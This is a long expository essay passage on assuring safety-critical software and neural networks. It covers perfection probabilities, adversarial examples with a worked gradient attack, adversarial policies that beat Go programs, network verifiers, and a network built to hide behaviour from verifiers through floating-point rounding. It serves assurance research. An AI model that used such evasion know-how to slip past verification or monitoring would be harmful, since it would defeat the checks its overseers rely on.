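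People can trust 180 million lines without reading them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a proof checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again.

What the theorems cover matters more for a claim of perfection. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such "logic bugs" rarely trigger the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. The valve program, for example, keeps running when it wrongly keeps the valve shut, so one could prove that it never crashes despite this fault. OpenNET reports that Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published specification.

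Most programs have no such specification, and AI is much less reliable at writing one than at proving theorems. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. They also cite a system that had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became true because no case could contradict it, and a checker would accept its proof. The 123 libraries mostly avoid this problem because their theorems came from existing tests, but the theorems therefore cover only what those tests check.

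### Putting a number on perfection

An assessor who accepts all this still has to decide how probable perfection is. Tests of the program itself help surprisingly little. Suppose the assessor has confidence p that the program is perfect, and believes with probability x that its pfd is above some value y. After n tests without a failure, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2015, the assessor's confidence in perfection may be as low as

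p / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

If an assessor is 90% confident that a program is perfect and sees a 5% chance that its pfd is above one in 1,000, the formula gives 94.7% confidence in perfection after 100,000 clean tests. More tests barely raise this figure. The tests have ruled out the 5% chance that the program is fairly unreliable. The other 5% is the chance that it is imperfect but fails too rarely for the tests to distinguish it from a perfect one.

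A nearly perfect program may be just as good in practice as a perfect one. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) therefore also uses "quasi-perfection", meaning close enough to perfect for a given purpose. The thesis treats formal proof as another kind of evidence, and allows for errors in the proof tools and the specification.

Makers of critical systems often ask regulators to trust them because their earlier systems worked. The 2018 paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues turns this into mathematics. Suppose a development process turns out perfect products with probability s, and that its imperfect products all have a pfd of q. If k earlier products have each handled n demands, the chance that none of them ever failed is

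[s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ]ᵏ

When n is large, imperfect products almost always show a fault, so the chance of k clean records is close to sᵏ. A process with s = 50% has about one chance in 1,000 of producing ten clean records. The chance is 35% for s = 90% and 90% for s = 99%. Ten clean records are therefore strong evidence that a process is not poor, but they hardly help to distinguish a good process from an excellent one.

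In one of the paper's examples, an assessor begins with a 5% doubt that the process achieves even s = 90%, and imperfect products fail once in 1,000 demands. Ten earlier products that each handled 10,000 demands without failure reduce this doubt to 2.1%, and fifty such products reduce it to 0.05%. Running the ten products a hundred times longer makes no real difference. If imperfect products fail only once in a million demands, the original ten records leave the doubt at almost 5%.

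Nobody knows q in reality, and if we drop the assumption that we do, clean records can increase the worst-case doubt. In another example, the assessor states only one belief about s and one about how often imperfect products pass their tests. After ten clean records, the worst-case doubt rises from 5% to 5.7%. The records fit a good process, but they fit even better a process that makes very reliable products of which slightly too few are perfect, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule that process out. If the assessor adds a few more beliefs, the worst-case doubt falls to 3.5% after ten products and 0.8% after fifty.

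The full method requires the assessor to supply seven numbers. Zhao and colleagues imagine a nuclear plant's operator and regulator negotiating each number instead of arguing over a single claim of perfection. This would at least show where they disagree. But the numbers in the paper are only illustrative, and the researchers doubt that many earlier products will usually be available.

The standards themselves have the same gap in their evidence, as Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998. The usual kind of study compares software developed with and without a standard, but according to Rushby and colleagues this would not fill the gap, because critical software should show almost no faults or failures to count. Besides questioning certifiers, they proposed in 2014 to count how many certified systems had never failed. Shaw judged in 2026 that software engineers had still not developed a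 systematic understanding of how their methods compare.

Counting how many of a process's products are perfect would also take a long time. A process that makes one imperfect product in every hundred, on average, has about a 5% chance of making 300 perfect ones in a row. Few makers of flight controls or reactor protection systems could point to 300 comparable products, so even a claim that the probability of imperfection is below one in 100 depends mostly on expert judgement.

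## Do learned models always have failures that can be found?

Assessors have few statistics on how often a good process produces a perfect conventional program, but they have more evidence about neural networks, and it is discouraging. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 image classifiers trained to resist attack. Every one misclassified some ordinary test images, and misclassified many more when an attacker had slightly altered them.

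### From found failures to imperfection

Bensalem and colleagues argue from results like these that a neural network is unlikely to be possibly perfect. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People can readily find inputs that a neural network gets wrong.
2. Some of these wrong answers would be critical failures, on demands that the system could really meet.
3. A system that would fail critically on even one such demand is not perfect.
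4. So a neural network that does a real-world job is very unlikely to be perfect.

The argument depends on the claim about critical failures on real demands, which does not appear in the paper by Bensalem and colleagues. The rule that one failure is enough comes from Littlewood and Rushby's definition. Bensalem and colleagues state the conclusion cautiously and don't claim to have proved that no perfect model can exist.

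The conclusion also covers networks that nobody has attacked yet. Extending it to them makes sense if the probability of imperfection is the share of comparable systems that are imperfect. Suppose an assessor starts with a uniform prior over that share and then sees 186 imperfect networks in a row. By the formula used earlier for test results, the chance that the next network is perfect is 1/188, or about 0.5%. This figure is only illustrative, because the 186 networks were research models not built for critical use.

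Bensalem and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on attacks. Engineers can sometimes make conventional software extremely reliable because they have a specification to build and check it against. They use machine learning when they can't program a function themselves, and they usually can't fully specify such a function either. An assessor who has found no failures in a network therefore still lacks most of the usual reasons to believe it has none.

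Two of the same researchers had been more hopeful three years earlier. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) treated a "possible perfect" network as the aim of development. They divided a network's errors by cause: training did not find the best network of the chosen design, the design itself is too limited, or the data are ambiguous, as when two people label the same image differently. They suggested that developers might become confident of having removed every error due to training or design, but the network would still make the errors that come from ambiguous data.

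### How a search finds a failure

Researchers call an input that fools a network in this way an *adversarial example*. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the term describes a mismatch between a person's decision and a network's, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

Suppose a camera watches a railway crossing, and a model must decide whether something is blocking the track. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the image has only four pixels, each with a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model computes

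score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.6

and reports "blocked" if the score is at least 0, and "clear" otherwise. For an image with brightnesses 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the score is 0.3, so the model correctly reports that the track is blocked.

An attacker who wants the answer "clear" must lower the score, which they can do by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.05, the brightnesses become 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.75. The score falls to −0.1, and the model classifies the track as clear.

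The largest fall that an attacker can cause is

number of pixels × change per pixel × average size of the weights

which here is 4 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.4. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, use this formula to explain why large images are so easy to attack. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, the weights still have an average size of 2, and the model gives a blocked track a very confident score of 60. Changing each pixel by 0.004, about one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, can lower the score by 80. Nobody looking at the image would notice.

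Random changes of the same size have far less effect, because most of them cancel out. If each pixel becomes lighter or darker by 0.004 at random, and every weight has a size of 2, the score typically moves by only about 0.8. The attacker can move it about 100 times as far, and 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. A tester could try millions of noisy images of the crossing and never see this model fail. Bastounis and colleagues describe a theorem with the same square-root gap, and conclude that testing a system with random disturbances is not enough.

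A neural network behaves almost like a simple weighted sum when its input changes only slightly, with its *gradient* as the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Developers already compute gradients to train networks, so an attacker can compute this one easily. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that moves the score toward a wrong answer, computes the gradient again, and repeats, while keeping the total change below some limit. An attacker who can't see inside the network can estimate the gradient by trying many inputs, or can train a copy and attack that.

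Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues soon explained them with the argument about weighted sums. Bastounis and colleagues took a photograph of a peacock that a network had classified correctly and altered it invisibly in three ways. The network classified the three altered versions as a scorpion, a Rottweiler and a toaster.

### How well do the best defences work?

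The most common defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered inputs. RobustBench, a public benchmark, tests the resulting networks with a standard set of four attacks. A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under all four attacks, which can alter each image only within a fixed limit.

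The table shows the best results Bunzel lists for three standard image sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Each pixel can change by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 for the CIFAR sets and 4 for ImageNet.

| Image set | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
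|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Even the best defended network on RobustBench's list fails on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images under attack. In early 2021 the best network failed on about a third, so progress has been slow, and the newest network on the list dates from 2024. These failure rates are lower limits, because a stronger attack can only raise them. RobustBench invites people to submit such attacks.

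Making a network resistant to small changes in an image doesn't make it categorize images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). One of the resistant networks used in the paper classified 74.7% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and about half when the images were altered to fool it.

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, compared the failure rates of networks under attack with those in safety standards. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and a smaller network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tested a range of defences against eight kinds of attack, with many different settings. They had each version classify 10,000 unaltered images, and ran every attack on the same 100 images.

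Each defence failed to help against at least one attack and made the networks less accurate on unaltered images. Under attack, the network for digits made roughly one error every ten seconds of computing, and the ResNet made about 100 errors per second. IEC 61508 allows a continuously running function at its strictest level only about 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per second. Meyers and colleagues estimated a rate of about 10⁻⁴ errors per second even from the unaltered images, a hundred million times that limit.

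These rates are a poor measure of safety. Meyers and colleagues divide the number of errors by the computing time, so, as they acknowledge, the same network gets a worse rate on a faster computer. They also count every misclassified image as a failure, whether or not it would endanger anyone. But a claim of perfection depends only on whether any of the errors would be critical and could occur in real use, whatever the rate.

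### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

An altered photograph may seem artificial because a camera might never produce it. The board game Go avoids this problem because an attacker can only make legal moves, so every position in an attack could arise in a real game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, even though amateurs could beat the opponent. It wins by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo fails to defend. When KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the opponent still won 72% of games. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several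 superhuman programs.

This was the second weakness the researchers found. The first opponent they trained tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, trained a new opponent against the repaired program, and discovered the attack on rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three more thorough defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to the program's training. The new version never lost to the original opponent, but the researchers then retrained that opponent, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, and it won 92% of its games. The second defence alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, and the third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The table shows how often newly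 trained opponents won when each program searched about 65,000 positions before every move.

| Defence | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

In all three cases, the opponents won with variants of the same attack on rings, which people can easily defend against. Another opponent found a quite different weakness in KataGo, where it needlessly gives away two stones.

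The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same took little computation. They think that training against enough different attacks might make a Go program fully robust, though nobody has yet shown this.

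*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar result for a network that helps to correct errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network reduced successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point, which had not mattered before.

Fixing faults before the final assessment supports a claim of perfection only if the developers eventually stop finding faults, and in these experiments they kept finding them.

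Go is an extreme case, however. Wang and colleagues knew before they began that KataGo must have weak spots, because no computer can work out perfect play in a game so complex. They showed that a program could outplay every human and still have a serious fault that an attacker could find fairly easily and a person could exploit. A very good record in ordinary games was therefore weak evidence that the program had no such faults. Deciding whether to shut down a reactor may be much simpler than playing Go, so perfection may be less hopeless there.

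Language models have similar problems. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports that an automated search found repeatable weaknesses in agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on several recent language models.

### Do mathematical theorems make failure inevitable?

Attackers have succeeded so often that some mathematicians have looked for a general reason. Bastounis and colleagues review a dozen theorems, most of which rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

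Their simplest example is a sphere of radius 1 with points spread evenly over it. Points north of the equator belong to class A, and points south of it to class B. On an ordinary globe, many points are far from the equator. Now suppose the space has a million dimensions, one for each pixel of an image. A point's squared coordinates must add up to 1, so on average each is a millionth, and at least 99.9% of the points lie less than 0.032 above or below the equator. A small step can therefore take almost any point across the equator and change the answer of any accurate classifier.

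But in this example, the classifier is right to change its answer. A point that crosses the equator moves from class A to class B, so even a classifier that never makes a mistake counts as vulnerable. By contrast, the altered photograph of a peacock still shows a peacock, so "toaster" is wrong. The example also assumes that the points are spread evenly and that the two classes touch, whereas a person sees no borderline case between most peacocks and most toasters.

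Gilmer and colleagues published a theorem in 2018 that comes closer to what happens with images. In it, the two classes lie on separate spheres, one inside the other, so a small step never changes the right answer. If a classifier gets a small fixed share of the points on a sphere wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about the sphere's radius divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For a million dimensions, that is about a thousandth of the radius. This would explain how a network can classify nearly every image correctly and still have an error very close to each one.

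The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, so it can't show that every classifier does. The same is true of a more general theorem that Meyers and colleagues cite, which applies to any imperfect classifier. Both theorems describe how close such a classifier's errors are likely to be.

Other theorems suggest that accurate and stable networks can exist but are hard to obtain. One shows that, for any fixed number and size of layers, there are data with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is open to attack. A larger network can be both accurate and stable on the same data. Another theorem shows that, for some data, a stable network and an unstable one can both have perfect accuracy and almost identical weights, so a developer who measured only accuracy could not tell which of the two training had produced. Both theorems use data that mathematicians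 constructed for the purpose, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a gap remains between such results and practical systems.

The theorems therefore plausibly explain why attacks work so well, but they do not prove that a learned model must have a failure. The evidence that people can easily find failures still comes from experiments.

### Attacks that would never happen

If the camera at the railway crossing is in a sealed housing with a secure connection, nobody can alter its images, so it may not matter that an attacker could have lowered the score from 60 to −20. Random noise of the same size as the attacker's change typically moves the score by 0.8. To cause a failure, the noise would have to be about 75 times stronger than usual in exactly the harmful direction, which would never happen in practice.

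A failure on an input that never occurs adds nothing to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Perfection is also relative to an environment, so an adversarial example that can't reach the camera is irrelevant, just as a surge to 26 bar is irrelevant at the plant whose pumps are too weak to produce one.

This objection accepts that attackers find wrong answers but disputes that those answers are failures on demands the system could receive in operation, a claim that Bensalem and colleagues leave unstated. For a closed system without attackers, I would say more strongly than they do that adversarial examples alone are not enough to refute perfection.

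The objection is much weaker where the public can change what the camera sees. Bastounis and colleagues list attacks that used printed stickers, patterned sheets of paper on clothing, and coloured spectacles, none of which required access to the computer. A developer who claims perfection for a self-driving car would have to show that nobody will ever put such a pattern in front of it.

Natural disturbances are harder to judge. Meyers and colleagues argue that dust, lens flare, rain or a failing sensor could have the same effect as an attack. Such disturbances change many neighbouring pixels together, so their effects may not cancel out the way random noise does. But Meyers and colleagues admit that not every disturbance makes errors more likely, and they did not measure how often natural ones cause failures.

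### Errors without an attacker

Networks also make mistakes on ordinary images. The best networks in Bunzel's comparison misclassify 0.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 9% of unaltered ImageNet images. These images come from the same collections as the training images, so a tester didn't have to search for strange inputs to find the failures.

If each image were a demand and each error a critical failure, even the 0.5% error rate would be five times the probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ required of the primary protection system at Sizewell B. The objection about attacks that never happen does little to weaken Bensalem and colleagues' argument, because people can find wrong answers without any attack.

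Defending against attacks can make these ordinary errors more common. The most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. Part of this gap comes from the networks' different designs. But when Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were still less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. At a sealed railway crossing, training the network to resist attacks might therefore cause failures without preventing any that would otherwise occur.

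Some of the errors are probably due to ambiguous images rather than flaws in the network. If two people disagree about what a blurred photograph shows, no network's answer can match both of theirs. Such errors still matter in a safety system. If fog hides a person on the track so completely that the image could equally show an empty crossing, a network given only that image can't always be right. The developers would need another sensor, or a rule that stops the train whenever the view is poor.

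A more serious objection is that most of these errors are harmless. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a motorcyclist will probably still brake. Bensalem and colleagues themselves mention misclassifications that don't affect what the system does. Meyers and colleagues note that overlooking a cyclist could kill someone, while braking for a cyclist who isn't there is more likely to cause minor injuries. Standard image tests count all errors equally, so a score of 91% on ImageNet doesn't measure how many errors would be critical in a particular system.

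This objection also concerns the step from wrong answers to critical failures, and its strength depends on the network's job. If a network's only job is to detect people on the track, overlooking a person is the failure that the safety case must exclude. It would be surprising if a network that makes many kinds of mistake never made that one, but developers would have to test the actual system to know.

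### Models with few possible inputs

The argument also generalizes from the networks that people have attacked to all networks used for real-world tasks. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks with a huge number of possible inputs, and a much smaller network might be different.

The railway crossing example supports this. Changing each pixel by 0.004 was enough to overturn a score of 60 when the image had 10,000 pixels. In a four-pixel image, the same change could lower the score by only 0.032, so the model would still have classified the track as blocked. Meyers and colleagues also found that more attacks failed on the handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10, probably because the digit images and the network were smaller.

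*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes agents that learned simple games by playing against themselves, including a card game with only six states. All of them played much worse when an attacker took away some of their legal moves. If the rules of the real game never do that, these results don't show that small models also fail on demands they could encounter.

For a very small input space, nobody needs to search for failures at all. Suppose the chemical plant replaced its valve program with a tiny neural network that reads the pressure from the same single byte. The byte has only 256 possible values, so an engineer could run the network on every one of them and confirm that it opens the valve whenever the stored value is over 80. The network would then have no failures left to find on its own inputs. (The valve would still stay shut at 26 bar, because the byte would still hold the wrong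 number.)

Such a network is an exception to the claim that people can always find failures, but it is not very useful, since a single line of ordinary code would do the same job. Developers want learned models for tasks like recognising a person in a camera image. The number of possible 10,000-pixel images with 256 brightness levels per pixel is about 24,000 digits long. No one can test them all, so confidence that a network handles every one correctly would have to come from a proof.

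## Could a learned model be proved free of faults?

A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. Researchers have built programs called *verifiers* that try to produce such proofs for neural networks. An engineer gives the verifier a network, a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. The verifier may prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or find a *counterexample*, an input whose output does not. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

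### Following a range of inputs through a network

Suppose the chemical plant's tiny valve network reads the pressure as an exact number instead of a single byte, so that nobody can try every value. The network has two neurons, A and B. Each uses a common function called a *ReLU*, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. For a pressure of x bar,

A = ReLU(x − 6)

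B = ReLU(x − 9)

score = A − B − 1

The network opens the valve if the score is above 0. The engineers want to prove that it opens the valve at every pressure from 8 to 12 bar.

The simplest method uses *interval bounds*, the lowest and highest values that each neuron can take. If x is between 8 and 12, then A is between 2 and 6. The input to B is between −1 and 3, so B is between 0 and 3. The lowest possible score combines the smallest A with the largest B, which gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. The highest is 6 − 0 − 1 = 5. Since this range includes negative scores, the verifier can't prove that the valve always opens.

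But the valve does always open. The score rises from 1 at 8 bar to 2 at 9 bar and then stays at 2. A score of −2 would require A to be 2, which happens only at 8 bar, and B to be 3, which happens only at 12 bar. Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for both neurons responding to the same pressure. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose ranges of the layer before, so they usually get looser with each layer.

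The verifier can get tighter bounds by splitting the range of pressures into pieces:

| Pressure (bar) | A | B | Bounds on the score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 3 | −2 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 to 9 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 9 to 10.5 | 3 to 4.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 2 |
| 10.5 to 12 | 4.5 to 6 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 2 |

The three smaller pieces cover the whole range, and the score is above 0 in each, so together they prove the property.

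A verifier can also use formulas instead of ranges. Above 9 bar, both neurons leave their inputs unchanged, so the score is (x − 6) − (x − 9) − 1, which is always 2. Below 9 bar, B is 0 and the score is x − 7. This gives exact answers but needs two cases for every neuron whose input could be positive or negative. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as a major challenge. The best current verifiers use quick, loose bounds to settle as many cases as they can and split only the rest.

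### Where proofs succeed

The standard test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to avoid collisions. Researchers compressed an early prototype into 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. A network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and selects one of five advisories. One property to prove is that the network does not select "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

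*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier verifiers could manage. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

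The competition grew from eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI model Claude, settled 3,108.

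The table shows the winner's results on some of these sets.

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying that controllers are safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifying small images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
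| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These rates depend heavily on which problems people submit. For the CIFAR-100 networks, for example, the organisers of that set left out images that a simple method could verify. Every property of the largest network has been settled, but some allow only a single pixel to change.

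The results for small controllers are the most encouraging for a claim of perfection. The six proofs in the first row cover every state within the system's bounds. Newly trained attackers got around the repairs to the Go programs, but a proof rules out every attack that would violate the proved property. Developers can also use a verifier during training, fix any faults it finds and verify the network again, which Littlewood and Rushby's rule permits before the final assessment.

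However, a proved property rarely covers everything a system must do. Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of them and on how both aircraft move in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movements and concluded that the networks were unsafe. The 2026 competition also included 50 new properties that require an output of an ACAS Xu network to move in only one direction as an input changes, and the verifiers found a counterexample to every one.

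### Proofs about small neighbourhoods

For image classifiers, a typical property is that the network gives the same answer for a photograph and for every image that differs from it by at most a few brightness steps in each pixel. If the verifier proves this, no adversarial example exists within that limit of that photograph. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any change within the limit.

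Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, the better of two networks had a certified accuracy of 35%. That is less than half the 75% robust accuracy of the best network on RobustBench, but no attack within the limit can lower it. Training for provability also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The certified network classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

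Even a certified accuracy of 100% would be far from perfection. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that nobody can list all the natural images around which a classifier's answer should stay the same. The choice of neighbourhood is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose small neighbourhoods because people agree that every image inside them shows the same thing, but the full set of images showing a blocked track, for example, is much larger and has no simple shape.

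Suppose a verifier has proved that the network at the railway crossing gives the right answer for one photograph of a blocked track and for every image within 2 steps of it. If a passing cloud then makes the whole scene 5 steps darker, the new image is outside that neighbourhood and the proof doesn't apply. The developers could verify the darker image as well, but they would have to do the same for every kind of light, weather and obstacle.

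### No formula for a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write down dangerous situations as ranges of distance, angle and speed. At the crossing, they want to prove that the model reports the track as blocked whenever a person is on it. To do so, a verifier needs a formula that separates images showing a person from all others, and nobody has one.

A proof of stability is a weak substitute for a proof of correctness. It shows that the network gives the same answer for all images close to a given one, and relies on a human label for whether that answer is right. A network that reported "blocked" for every image would be perfectly stable, but it would stop trains even when the track was clear.

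One way around the problem is to use a second network to describe the images. In the competition's taxiway problems, a *generative model* (a network that produces images) takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two numbers for other variations in the scene, and draws what the camera would see. The controller steers from that image. The verifier treats both networks as one, so it can prove statements about all positions in a range, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. But these proofs cover only images that the generative model can draw, so they would not cover a wet taxiway at sunset if the model never learned to draw one.

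Researchers who work on language make a similar compromise. For the competition's *safeNLP* problems, a large language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network sorts these into two classes, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The verifier checks only the small network, on regions around rewordings that the researchers generated. Of the 1,080 regions, 662 contained a counterexample. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the regions may not cover all real rewordings.

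### When the proof and the computer disagree

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. If the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1, it gets 1. The order of the steps can depend on the chip, the software and how many images the network processes at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different results on different machines.

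Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a proof false. They used the verifier MIPVerify on networks trained to resist attack. They adjusted the brightness of each of 64 images until the verifier could only just certify that the network would classify all sufficiently similar images correctly. They then found the image in that certified set that came closest to being misclassified, and altered it by tiny random amounts. They tested each of the 64 images with five ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the real software misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out.

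Jia and Rinard had to look for images at the edge of a safe region, so rounding errors of this kind are probably rare in ordinary use. An attacker who supplies the network can make them far more damaging. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a few neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that its behaviour depended on the computer's rounding. One version classified 98% of digits correctly with 64-bit numbers but only 0.1% with 32-bit numbers. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden behaviour.

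Engineers could close this gap for a safety function that always runs on the same hardware. Szász and colleagues expect bounds to be reliable if the verifier uses exactly the same order of operations and rounding as the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's calculations to coarse steps, so that rounding removes any small discrepancy. Both remedies limit the choice of hardware or network, but closing the gap is a fairly ordinary engineering problem, unlike the lack of a formula for a pedestrian.

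Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. For the vision transformers, one tool reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The designers of this set had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not expose a tool that claims to have proved false properties.

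On a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one property must therefore have both a "proof" and a "counterexample". No tool lost points for this contradiction, probably because the rules allow tiny numerical differences in the outputs.

The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as is already possible for conventional software.

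### Does assurance require understanding?

Bloomfield and Rushby have a more general reason to doubt that anyone could show that a learned model has no faults. Since tests alone can't justify enough confidence in the most critical systems, they argue that the rest must come from a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes them, and why people should believe the developers implemented the design correctly.

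A reviewer of the original valve program can point to the line that compares the pressure with 8 bar and explain why it is there. Most of the weights in a trained network have no such explanation. The developers choose the network's structure and the training data, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the necessary understanding of learned models is currently infeasible, and that systems using these models therefore cannot rely mainly on avoiding faults to be safe.

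Verifiers have settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties even though nobody can explain the networks' 13,000 parameters one by one. If an engineer could write down everything that a controller must do, a sound proof would justify great confidence in it, even if nobody understood its weights. The engineer would still have to understand the aircraft and its hazards to know that the list was complete. The argument from understanding therefore seems weakest for small controllers and strongest for tasks like recognising people, where engineers have neither an explanation of the network nor a specification to prove it against.

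Researchers in *interpretability* try to supply the missing explanation by working out what the parts of a trained network do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the steps one of Anthropic's models took to produce its answers. They found, for example, that the model picked a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with that word. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

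This is real progress, but the kind of assurance Bloomfield and Rushby describe requires much more. Explaining how a network reached one answer doesn't show what it will do with other inputs. Even if researchers understood 99% of a network's parts, the remaining 1% could still cause a rare failure. Interpretability could help more if it let researchers replace a network with a short program that does the same job, which assessors could then review and verify in the usual way. In the meantime, it can help developers find faults before the final assessment.

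### Guaranteed Safe AI

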